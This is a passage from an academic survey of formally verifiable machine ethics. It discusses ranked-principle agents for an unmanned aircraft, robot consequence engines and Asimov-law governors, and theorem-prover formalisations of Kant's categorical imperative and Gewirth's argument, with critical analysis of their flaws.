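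Dennis and Fisher argue that developers cannot always avoid such a fault by gathering requirements more carefully, particularly if the system keeps adapting to its users' values after installation. They suggest that such a system could re-check itself against standard scenarios and flag any preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. They distinguish these checks from proofs that a program applies its chosen theory correctly. Such checks would have caught the fault here, because only fire and daylight vary, and one of their four combinations is a fire at night.

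Sign-off also raises the question of whose approval counts. Dennis and colleagues ask who gets left out when engineers consult stakeholders, and when society's values should override a household's. Consulting people could still have helped in the fire example, since almost anyone could have told the developers that the house should turn on the lights and get everybody out.

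## An aircraft and a robot that rank their ethical principles

To apply double effect to the burning house, engineers had to trace causes and list intentions, and one misplaced penalty was enough to stop the evacuation. Ranking principles takes less work. Engineers list what the machine should avoid in order of seriousness, then label each available option with the items it would violate. The machine takes the option whose violations are least serious. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave an agent such a ranking and proved that it carries out the plan it believes is the most ethical available. Their main example was an unmanned aircraft.

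### How the agent chooses a plan

The aircraft's decisions come from a BDI agent, an agent programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal of avoiding a collision. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, for instance that it has no escape route yet. The body is a list of steps, such as requesting a route to the right, following it and waiting. The agent repeatedly checks its sensors, updates its beliefs, looks for plans whose trigger and guard match, and adds the body of one to its intentions.

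The aircraft's ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. The agent uses its ranking only when no plan applies or every applicable plan has failed. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes this step in Ethan, a prototype language. The agent requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it risks violating. The agent sends the planner the relevant concerns but not their ranking, so its policy stays private. In the prototype, the planner was a stand-in with fixed answers for each scenario.

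Dennis and Fisher restate the definitions behind the 2016 system:

- An abstract ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. For example, φ might be "no person comes to harm".
- An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them by how unethical it is to violate them. Two principles may share a rank, but no two may be incomparable. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, so violating a real principle is always worse than violating none.

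The agent prefers plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity". The 2013 definition of this ordering has two clauses, which amount to a single rule if one pairs off the violations that two plans share. The plan that violates fewer principles at the most serious rank is more ethical. If both plans violate the same number there, the comparison moves down to the next rank, and so on. Plans that violate the same number at every rank are equally ethical.

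In one of the 2013 scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left would damage the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit a member of staff (rank 3), and going straight on might hit a manned aircraft (rank 4). The agent turns left, although going straight on violates only one concern, because a rank-4 violation is worse than any number of violations at ranks 1 and 2. The program printed in the paper ranks the same concerns in reverse, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft to 1 for the manned one. Under the paper's definition, an agent using that table would go straight on. The running program evidently treated lower numbers as more serious, but a proof that an agent obeys its table does not show that the ranks were entered in the right order.

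Unlike the contrary-to-duty obligations in Chisholm's puzzle, which apply only after a breach, all of the aircraft's principles are in force at once.

### Four places to land

In the emergency landing, the policy has four principles. From most to least serious, they are: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. Dennis and Fisher give four possible sites. An empty field violates nothing, and a field containing people violates the first principle. An empty public road and a field with overhead power lines each violate only the principle about property. The agent must choose one of the sites it has:

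| Available sites | Choice under the policy |
|---|---|
| All four | Empty field |
| Road, power lines, people | Road and power lines tie |
| Road, power lines | Road and power lines tie |
| Road, people | Road |
| Power lines, people | Power lines |
| People only | Field containing people |

Four sites give fifteen possible combinations, and the policy leaves a tie in two of them. Many people would say the road is better, because landing among power lines endangers objects on the ground as well as the lines themselves. The policy does not capture this difference because all the damage falls under "property", and it records only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly.

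The 2013 version of the scenario had no such tie. It ranked damage to infrastructure (rank 4) separately from collisions with objects on the ground (rank 3). Landing at either site would violate the concern about infrastructure and a rule against low flying, but only landing at the power lines would also threaten objects on the ground and the aircraft, so the agent chose the road. Whether the agent has a reason to prefer the road therefore depends on how finely an engineer divides up "property". The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the 2013 brake and landing scenarios both treat it as the least serious concern.

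### What the model checker covered

The team used the MCAPL framework, which contains a toolkit for writing agent-language interpreters in Java and a model checker called AJPF. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs a Java program in a modified virtual machine. Whenever the agent receives information that could vary, AJPF supplies one possibility and follows the program until the program finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then backtracks and supplies the next possibility. It therefore checks the agent program itself rather than a separate description of it, although the programmers still have to model the agent's surroundings.

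Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists three ways in which the team varied the aircraft's situation:

- They used anonymous plans and gave them every combination of violated concerns.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, as in the landing case.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

For the first of these, a component that labelled plans at random replaced the emergency planner, and the model checker covered every possible labelling (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*). *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the result by saying that the agent selected a plan that violated a principle only when all the other options were worse. "No better" would be more accurate, since plans can tie.

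The 2013 paper reports the size of one such check. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), and returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing also risks hitting an aircraft and in addition violates a low-flying rule (rank 2) and endangers objects on the ground (rank 3). The model checker tried every pattern of success and failure against four properties, one for each concern. With φ₄ for "do not collide with aircraft", the last of them is:

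□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ₄, it believes that every plan it has not yet tried also violates it. For a less serious concern, the list in brackets also includes every concern that is equally or more serious. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify on a desktop computer of the time, and the search covered 54 states.

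These four properties do not guarantee that the agent takes the most ethical option. Once the left turn has failed, the agent should return to base, because an emergency landing carries the same rank-4 risk and two further violations. But an agent that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four formulas, since returning to base also violates φ₄. The formulas compare the gravity of the violations but not their number. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. They were also unhappy at having to add beliefs to the agent purely for verification, because such beliefs can affect how the program runs.

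### A robot that simulates the consequences

The aircraft's planner simply listed the concerns a plan would violate. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that instead uses a "consequence engine" to simulate each action open to it and score the outcome for everyone involved: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses as usual among the safe actions. Otherwise it may take only the actions that are least dangerous for the person, even if that means bumping into them.

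In the experiments, small robots stood in for the people. The robot being tested never fell into the hole, and when one "person" was heading for the hole, it diverted them every time. When two were heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. Winfield's original implementation combined everything into one weighted score. The new version first selects the actions with the lowest total score for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for the robot, and finally picks the one that brings the robot nearest its goal. The test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could cross the grid in a single straight move, and at each step each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards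 the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because this can happen in the model. For each person, it did prove that if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in. The team then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never falls in, but the second does with probability 0.71875. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until they have moved, and by then it has gone to the far corner, with the hole between it and the second person. The theorem about the second person still holds because it covers only cases in which the robot believes it has a safe path. The figures differ greatly from those in the robot experiments, which Dennis and Slavkovik attribute largely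 to the differences between the grid and the real arena.

The team also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each one lead to any combination, including none, of four bad outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 cases altogether. In every case, the engine selected an action that put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would have done so too.

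### Asimov's laws as a governor

A consequence engine that only evaluates the actions it receives cannot rescue anyone unless one of those actions is a rescue. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore added a planner. If every available task would leave a person too close to danger, the planner generates three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could intercept them. A BDI-style governor then chooses among all the tasks.

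The governor ranks tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but do not regard them as a workable code of ethics. The governor compares two tasks first by how far each keeps the person from danger, then by how close each brings the robot to its objective, and finally by how far each keeps the robot from danger. In the experiments, which used two NAO humanoid robots, one of them playing the human, two tasks were equal under the first law if both kept the "human" at least 1.5 metres from danger.

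A model checker can try every result of comparing distances, though not every distance, because there are infinitely many. Dennis and Fisher explain that for each pair of tasks and each law, the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. With two tasks and three laws, this gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so varying every pair freely would give 27³ = 19,683 combinations, including circular rankings that no real distances could produce. AJPF searched the possibilities for two and for three tasks and verified, for instance, that if the governor selected a task that violated the third law, all the other tasks violated the first or the second.

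The proof shows that the governor applies the laws in the right order, but it does not cover the code that works out which task keeps a person further from danger. The formula that Bremner and colleagues print for this comparison has its inequalities reversed, so taken literally it ranks a task higher if it leaves the person closer to danger. Their prose makes the intended meaning clear, but the proofs would still have succeeded if the robot's code had contained the same error.

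### Correct reasoning and correct rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish between proving that a program applies its ethical theory correctly and checking, in specific scenarios, that its developers chose the right rules. The proof about the Asimov governor showed only that the program ranks tasks as the laws require. In the landing case, the team tested the rules themselves by checking that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available.

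The scenarios test only whether people rank above property, because none of the four landing sites threatens animals or violates the principle about the aircraft itself. Four principles can be ordered in 24 ways if no two share a rank. The 12 orders that put people above property all produce the same choices as the official policy, including one that treats harming a sheep as worse than harming a person. A better set of scenarios would force a choice between each principle and the next one down, which takes only three comparisons here. It would also include the choice between the road and the power lines, which would have revealed the tie.

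### Proof obligations and requirements over time

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, object that the consequence engine applies ethics only when the robot chooses between actions. They turn a ranking of rules into properties that must hold throughout an agent's behaviour, and use a theorem prover to prove them. They define a moral rule as one that states which values a variable may take in a given context. An ethical rule ranks the moral rules, and the ranking can depend on the circumstances.

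Suppose an agent controls the traffic light on road 1, at a crossroads with road 2. The first moral rule requires its light to be orange or red whenever the light on road 2 is green or orange. The second requires its light always to be green, because road 1 is a priority road. The ethical rule puts the first above the second. Mermet and Simon generate three sorts of proof obligation from this:

- The higher rule must hold wherever it applies.
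- Where the higher rule does not apply, the lower one must hold.
- Where both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent must choose such a value.

Here no colour satisfies both rules, so the third obligation does not apply. The agent must show orange or red while road 2 has green or orange, and green otherwise. This is sensible for a traffic light, but the method works less well for quantities. Two of their other rules tell a car to drive at no more than 30 km/h on ice and at no less than 80 km/h on a motorway. On an icy motorway, if caution comes first, the second rule cannot hold and so requires nothing. A car doing 5 km/h satisfies the proof obligations just as one doing 30 does, although the slower car is more of a nuisance to other drivers. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, a follow-up by Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, derives the order of the rules from a system of values.

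Some requirements cannot be checked by looking at one choice at a time. For example, a program that must delete personal data after use breaks this rule only if it never deletes the data. Deontic temporal logic can express such requirements because it combines operators for obligation with operators for time. O◇*p* means that *p* ought to happen eventually (◇), and O□*p* means that *p* ought to hold at all times (□).

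Priya and Rao developed a logic of this kind in 2025. Drechsler and Plump (2026) write in *Formal Raising* that it expresses requirements such as fairness and explainability for a whole system. Priya and Rao used an automated theorem prover to apply it to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Fairness of this sort depends on how a system treats many people, so it cannot be judged from a single decision. Somebody has to measure the system's record and give the results to the prover as premises.

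### Hard rules and reported ties

Drechsler and Plump propose Formal Raising, which would apply the aircraft's ordering of ethical principles to language models. It builds on "model raising", the idea that a model should acquire values from the start of its training instead of having them added afterwards. Formal Raising would state some of these values as properties that a computer can check, and use the results of the checks to produce training examples and to choose between actions. So far, they have built only the part that compares actions, a short C program. They consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of a language model with current techniques.

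Each property has a priority, for example 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, the program counts the violations at each level, starting from the top, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. The aircraft uses the same procedure. If an attacker asks where someone is, lying violates truthfulness and telling the truth endangers a life, so the program chooses the lie. It does this without a special exception for lies that save lives, and still records the lie as a violation.

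The program departs from Ethan's ordering in two ways. First, it reports ties. Given a choice between the road and the power lines, it would indicate that its rules do not decide between them. Drechsler and Plump suggest that another part of the system could then ask a person or fall back on a non-ethical goal, and argue that an arbitrary choice would give a false impression of certainty. This seems right, though an aircraft running out of fuel may not have time to ask a person.

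The second difference is that designers can mark a property as hard. The program then rejects any action that violates it as long as some alternative violates no hard property. Drechsler and Plump give non-discrimination as an example, illustrated by an action that discriminates to avoid a minor inconvenience. But their table does not mark protection of life as hard, so if one action saved a life by using a discriminatory criterion and the other let the person die, the program would let the person die. This result is hard to defend, and like the refusal in the burning house, it follows from two table entries that each look reasonable.

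### Numbers and risks

Under a strict ranking, no number of lesser violations can outweigh one greater violation. The aircraft would black out a town to avoid hitting a single sheep, unless someone had also labelled the blackout as a danger to people. Penalties of 8 for people, 4 for animals, 2 for the aircraft and 1 for property would give the same results, because each penalty is larger than all the lesser ones combined. A strict ranking of a few yes-or-no principles is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum with steep weights. The equivalence fails when a program counts victims, because two animals would then weigh as much as one person, and under any fixed set of penalties, enough animals would outweigh a person.

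The aircraft's ranking ignores how many people would be harmed. Landing in a field with one walker and landing in a field with a hundred children both violate "do not harm people", so the aircraft treats them as equally bad. This is a more serious fault than the one in the sheep example, because hardly anyone would defend it. The rewritten consequence engine avoids it by adding up the scores for all the humans, but this lets lesser harms outweigh greater ones. With Winfield's scores, three people colliding with something (12) is worse than one person falling into the hole (10), so the engine would let the one person fall to spare the other three. This never came up because the grid contained only two people. The engine still ranks any harm to a human above any harm to the robot, so, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot express the view that a robot may come too close to a person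 to escape its own destruction.

Risk is harder to fit into a ranking. The aircraft's planner labels a plan with the concerns it *risks* violating, but attaches no probability. If a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone gets the label "people", it counts the same as a certain collision. If it doesn't get the label, whoever programmed the planner has decided how much risk to human life is acceptable, and that decision lies outside the agent whose reasoning the model checker examined. Ranking the probabilities themselves would not help much, because hardly any two landing sites carry exactly the same risk to people. Even a tiny difference in that risk would decide the choice, so the other principles would almost never matter.

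Bremner and colleagues' thresholds would avoid this problem if they applied to the level of risk rather than to the difference between two risks. Suppose sites A, B and C carry risks to people of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and that C damages the least property and A the most. If the program ignores differences of less than one percentage point, it prefers B to A and C to B because they damage less property, but it prefers A to C because A is safer for people. No site is then best, and Bremner and colleagues' software does nothing when it cannot find a best option. If the program instead treats every risk below 1% as acceptable, it chooses B.

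Their governor uses thresholds of this second type, and they acknowledge that the choice of numbers partly determines the robot's ethics. For example, a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more likely to protect itself. PRISM can calculate how often a finished design fails, as it did for the second person on the grid, but the consequence engine did not use those probabilities when choosing actions. In 2023 Dennis still listed how risk and uncertainty interact with these methods as future work.

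## Kant's universal law written as logic

The aircraft and the Asimov governor rank wrongs that somebody listed in advance. Immanuel Kant instead tried to derive duties from a single principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The first version, the Formula of the Universal Law, tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which an agent takes herself to be acting, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money." To apply the formula, she imagines a world in which everyone acts on this maxim and asks whether she could will to act on it there without contradiction. Unlike the Golden Rule, the test does not depend on whether she would like such a world.

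A program that could run this test would not need a table of forbidden actions. It would also evaluate an action together with its purpose, so a surgeon's cut and a murderer's cut could get different verdicts.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant's interpreters disagree about what sort of contradiction he meant. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sorts their answers into three groups:

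- On the logical reading, nobody can even conceive of the action in the imagined world. If everyone who needed money made false promises, the practice of promising would not exist, so there would be no promises to make falsely.
- On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature. For example, universal murder conflicts with the natural purpose of happiness.
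- On the practical reading, the action no longer achieves its purpose. A false promise gets no money in a world where nobody believes promises.

On the logical reading, it is hard to show that killing is wrong, because killing does not depend on any convention and stays possible however many people do it. The teleological reading can rule out killing, but only by assuming that people have built-in purposes. The practical reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard championed, rules it out without that assumption. Someone who murders a rival to get a job would gain little if everyone did the same, because another rival would murder her. Both of the main formalisations use the practical reading.

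### The formula as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the formula in Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, which has the conditional obligations that Chisholm's puzzle calls for. Other researchers had already encoded this logic in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, and Singh added about 100 lines. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. The main definitions are these:

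- An agent wills a maxim if, at every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
- A maxim is effective for an agent if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

The last line is the Formula of the Universal Law. Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, found a counterexample to the formula in the original logic. The formula therefore did not follow from that logic, and Singh had to add it as an axiom. Nitpick then found a model that satisfies all the axioms, so the enlarged logic is consistent. Singh restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims after finding that it otherwise led to inconsistency. A maxim such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is badly formed because its circumstances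 already contain the act and the goal.

Singh wrote eight tests to check the formalisation against the philosophical literature. Most are sentences that Isabelle tries to prove or refute, for instance that an obligation on one person is an obligation on everyone, or that obligations never contradict each other. Other tests check whether the system can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The original logic failed all eight tests, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. The comparison is useful, but Singh also used the tests while writing the formalisation, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

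Singh then applied the system to two old problems. The first is the criticism that Kant's ban on lying would also ban jokes. Korsgaard replied that a liar needs someone to believe the falsehood, while a joker does not. Singh assumed that if everyone lies about a particular statement, nobody will believe it, and used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. In the second problem, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argued that the murderer must be hiding his purpose, so the householder's maxim is to lie to a liar, and this lie still works when everyone tells it. Singh used Isabelle to prove that this lie is permissible.

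The printed definition of "well-formed" casts doubt on both permissions. The English version requires only that the circumstances not contain the act or the goal, but the formula requires that at every world the circumstances hold and neither the act nor the goal does. An agent with such a maxim never does the act, and so never wills the maxim in Singh's sense. Since there is no world where everyone wills the maxim, it is trivially true that the maxim is not effective when everyone wills it. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including the joker's. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, a proof that a well-formed joke is permissible can succeed only because its assumptions contradict each other or the axioms, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof about the murderer looks suspicious too, since according to a comment in the code it uses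 none of the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard.

The eight tests would not reveal this fault, because none of them requires the system to permit anything. A simple repair, following the English definition, would be to require only that the circumstances do not guarantee the act or the goal at *every* world. Somebody would then have to check that the logic is consistent and rerun the tests.

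### From one maxim to a universal law

Olson's logic is called FULL, short for "Formula of the Universal Law Logic". It leaves circumstances out of the maxim and says more about what it is to will something. It has four main operators:

- Does(*a*, *b*): agent *a* does action *b*.
- Causes(φ, ψ): doing or omitting the action in φ causes ψ.
- Wills(*a*, φ): agent *a* wills that φ be true.
- For(φ, ψ): the maxim "I will do φ in order to achieve ψ".

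Rules of inference define these operators. An agent who wills φ does not will its negation, and wills everything that φ implies. If an agent acts on a maxim, the agent does the action and wills the purpose, and the action is a cause of the purpose. Under the rule about implications, if switching a trolley will kill a man on the side track, an agent who wills to switch it also wills his death. FULL therefore cannot distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm, a distinction on which the doctrine of double effect depends.

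Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay a loan. Her maxim M is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To turn a maxim into a universal law, FULL replaces the names with variables. "For all" governs the agent and anything named in the purpose, and "there is some" governs anything else named in the action. Karli's maxim becomes the law U:

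∀*x* (Wills(*x*, HasTravelMoney(*x*)) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)))

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes somebody a false promise. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the agent's willing both M and U, given the background facts. Olson supplies three such facts:

- B1: someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes the promise.
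- B3: people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills U. (assumption)
2. Karli wills M. (assumption)
3. She wills that somebody makes a false promise. (from 1 and B1)
4. She wills that nobody believes promises to repay. (from 3 and B3)
5. She wills that promising does not cause anyone to have travel money. (from 4 and B2)
6. She wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money. (from 5, since a false promise is a promise)
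7. She does not will that it causes her to have the money. (from 6, by the consistency of the will)
8. She wills that it does cause her to have the money. (from 2, since acting on a maxim implies that the action causes the purpose)
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

B3 is the weak point because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's maxim includes a false promise, so line 3 follows from line 2, and the contradiction appears without B1 or the universal law, which is supposed to be central to Kant's test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If B3 were changed so that trust collapses when *most* people who want money make false promises, the derivation would need the universal law.

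### The other two cases and the facts they need

In the second case, Karli plans to murder the other candidate for a job so that she will be hired and hold the job securely. Olson adds the facts that murdering rivals secures a job only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so her crime does not secure the job. She therefore wills both that the murder achieves its purpose and that it does not. The contradiction here requires the universal law, because Karli's crime alone does not put her in danger.

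The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. The two facts are that every agent wills leisure time and that everyone needs someone else's help to stay alive at some point, if only in infancy. FULL also has a general rule that an agent must be alive to will anything. If nobody helps anybody, Karli is dead, so by willing the law she wills that she is both alive and not alive.

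Kant distinguished contradictions in conception, which give rise to strict duties, from contradictions in the will, which give rise to wide duties to do something sometimes and to some extent. In FULL, they differ in form. The contradiction in the first two cases concerns whether the action achieves its purpose, and in the third it concerns something that all willing requires. The third case produces a peculiar duty, because FULL defines an obligation by reversing the action and keeping the purpose. Karli must therefore help someone *in order to have leisure time*.

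Deriving the three moral conclusions took only seven facts and one rule about being alive, none of which is a moral judgment. Singh's proof about lying needed only a definition of lying and the assumption about trust, besides some technical conditions. But these lists are short because people who knew the intended conclusion chose them. A robot would have to find the relevant facts among everything it knew, and a missing fact makes the test more permissive. If a robot knew nothing about rivals, it would find no contradiction in the plan to murder one and would class the murder as permissible.

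### Using people merely as means

Kant's second version of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Humanity, requires treating people as ends and never merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) added it to HERA, the library that also tests for double effect, in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Their models record whom each action and consequence affects, and whether it helps or harms them. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. It is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end in this sense.

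Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of using someone as a means. Under the first, an action uses someone as a means if something it causes affects them and in turn brings about a goal. Under the second, the action only needs a direct consequence that affects them. Switching the trolley passes under the first definition because the death on the side track does not help to save the five. It fails under the second because the action affects the person on the side track and none of its goals benefits that person.

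This method handles the false promise without any facts about trust. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice intending to keep the money forever, which harms her, so he treats her as a means and not an end. The method also permits an amputation that saves the patient's life, which HERA's version of double effect would forbid. However, an engineer has to enter who benefits and who suffers, and Olson objects that the verdict therefore depends on an informal and subjective notion.

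The formalisation can also be surprisingly strict. Bob acts impermissibly if he gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, even though everyone is happier. By the same rule, a passenger must count the taxi driver's earnings among their own goals, which few Kantians would require. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the wrong of a false promise partly to the victim's lack of consent. The taxi driver has consented to the fare, but HERA's models do not represent consent.

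In another of Lindner and Bentzen's cases, Bob lets Alice drown. Both definitions permit this because he is not using her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add the principle that one should choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's view that talented people have a duty to develop their talents.

### Testing Gewirth's argument

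Singh and Olson take Kant's principle as given. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from premises that are not moral, and when researchers formalised his argument, the prover tested the theory itself. His Principle of Generic Consistency says that every agent must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. In outline, each agent reasons like this:

1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
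2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so others ought not to interfere.
6. Every agent therefore has the same right.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes the argument in an extended version of the logic that Singh later used. The extension handles words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The proof also supports Gewirth's claim that the step from "I" to "every agent" is purely logical, provided one accepts a special notion of necessity suited to words like "I".

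The proof works only with premises that Gewirth had not stated. In the full version of the encoding, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, mark the ones they added:

- Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it.
- If something is possible, and an agent regards it as good almost by definition, then it ought to come about.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.

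They also had to define interference, and they defined it so that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible. Taken literally, this implies that if an incurable illness rules out a person's well-being, somebody is interfering with it. The proof uses the definition to get from "my well-being ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with it", so a defender of Gewirth would have to find a more plausible definition.

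Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they found in Gewirth's argument as minor. That seems too generous in the case of the second premise they added, although they call it the weakest they could find that makes the argument work. Gewirth has to get from what an agent values to what other people owe her, and the "ought" comes from this premise. Under this premise, if an agent regards something as good in the required way, then it ought to come about, and not merely from her point of view. Someone who doubted that my needs give you obligations would reject exactly this premise. The formalisation does not refute Gewirth, but it shows that his defenders need to argue for this premise.

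### Who chooses the maxim?

An old objection to Kant is that people can tailor a maxim until it passes the universal law test. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so their lies would not destroy trust, and the maxim passes. Singh concedes that rejecting the maxim because a name is morally irrelevant requires an account of which circumstances are relevant, which the system lacks.

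Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to avoid this problem, and replacing names with variables also removes John Doe. But the description of the action can still be tailored. For example, the test may permit Karli to commit the murder if her maxim says that she "destroys a collection of cells", which is true. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. Omitting circumstances also makes it harder to state Korsgaard's solution for the murderer at the door, which depends on the murderer being a liar.

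A poor description can also make an innocent act fail the test. Critics point out that if every man married a man, sexual reproduction would stop, so a man's maxim of marrying a man seems to fail. Kantians reply that the true maxim is to marry the person one loves, which passes. The reply is convincing, but people probably recognise the true maxim because they already know what the verdict should be. A machine built to find the verdict could not rely on already knowing it.

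The formalisers disagree about how settled the interpretation of Kant is. Singh calls the debates over maxims and the universal law close to settled, while Olson says philosophers are divided over the meaning of "contradiction" and also dispute whether murder produces a contradiction in conception or in the will. Lindner and Bentzen say that a correct interpretation of Kant was never their goal. Formalisation makes the disagreement easier to examine, since Singh could run the same tests on Kroy's version and compare the results. Another possible objection is that Kant was writing about rational beings with a will of their own, which machines may not be. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, considers this criticism too quick and argues that AI systems can be aligned within a Kantian framework without being moral agents.

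### Learning "ought" from "is"

Olson's main argument for starting from axioms is that a purely learned ethics infers what people ought to do from what they do or think. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that factual premises alone never imply a moral conclusion. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) made a similar criticism of Delphi, a system trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. Delphi's creators had said in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that their aims were mainly descriptive. The system would model the fact that people think abandoning babies is bad, without asserting that it is bad. *A Word on Machine Ethics* replied that a machine that issues moral judgements cannot avoid prescribing.

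A supporter of learned ethics could fill the logical gap with the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects this premise because people often behave badly. If the trainers filter out the bad behaviour, the machine learns the trainers' principles, which then need their own defence. A supporter could instead assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in its details, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this only relocates the gap.

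That reply applies equally to Kantian logic. Singh had to add the universal law as an axiom because it did not follow from the rest. Olson describes FULL as reasoning from non-normative principles, but the rule that a maxim is impermissible if it leads to a contradiction is itself a norm. A sceptic can ask why anyone should obey it. The argument from Hume therefore gives no reason to think that a Kantian machine's verdicts are more often right than a trained model's. The formalists can still fairly claim that their moral premise is written down in one place, where people can dispute it.

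### Lazar's objection

In his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls translating the categorical imperative into programming languages "obviously ludicrous", citing Lindner and Bentzen as an example. He is just as dismissive of training machines to imitate human behaviour. His reason is that the systems of the time had nothing like the morally informed perception that even rudimentary moral skill requires.

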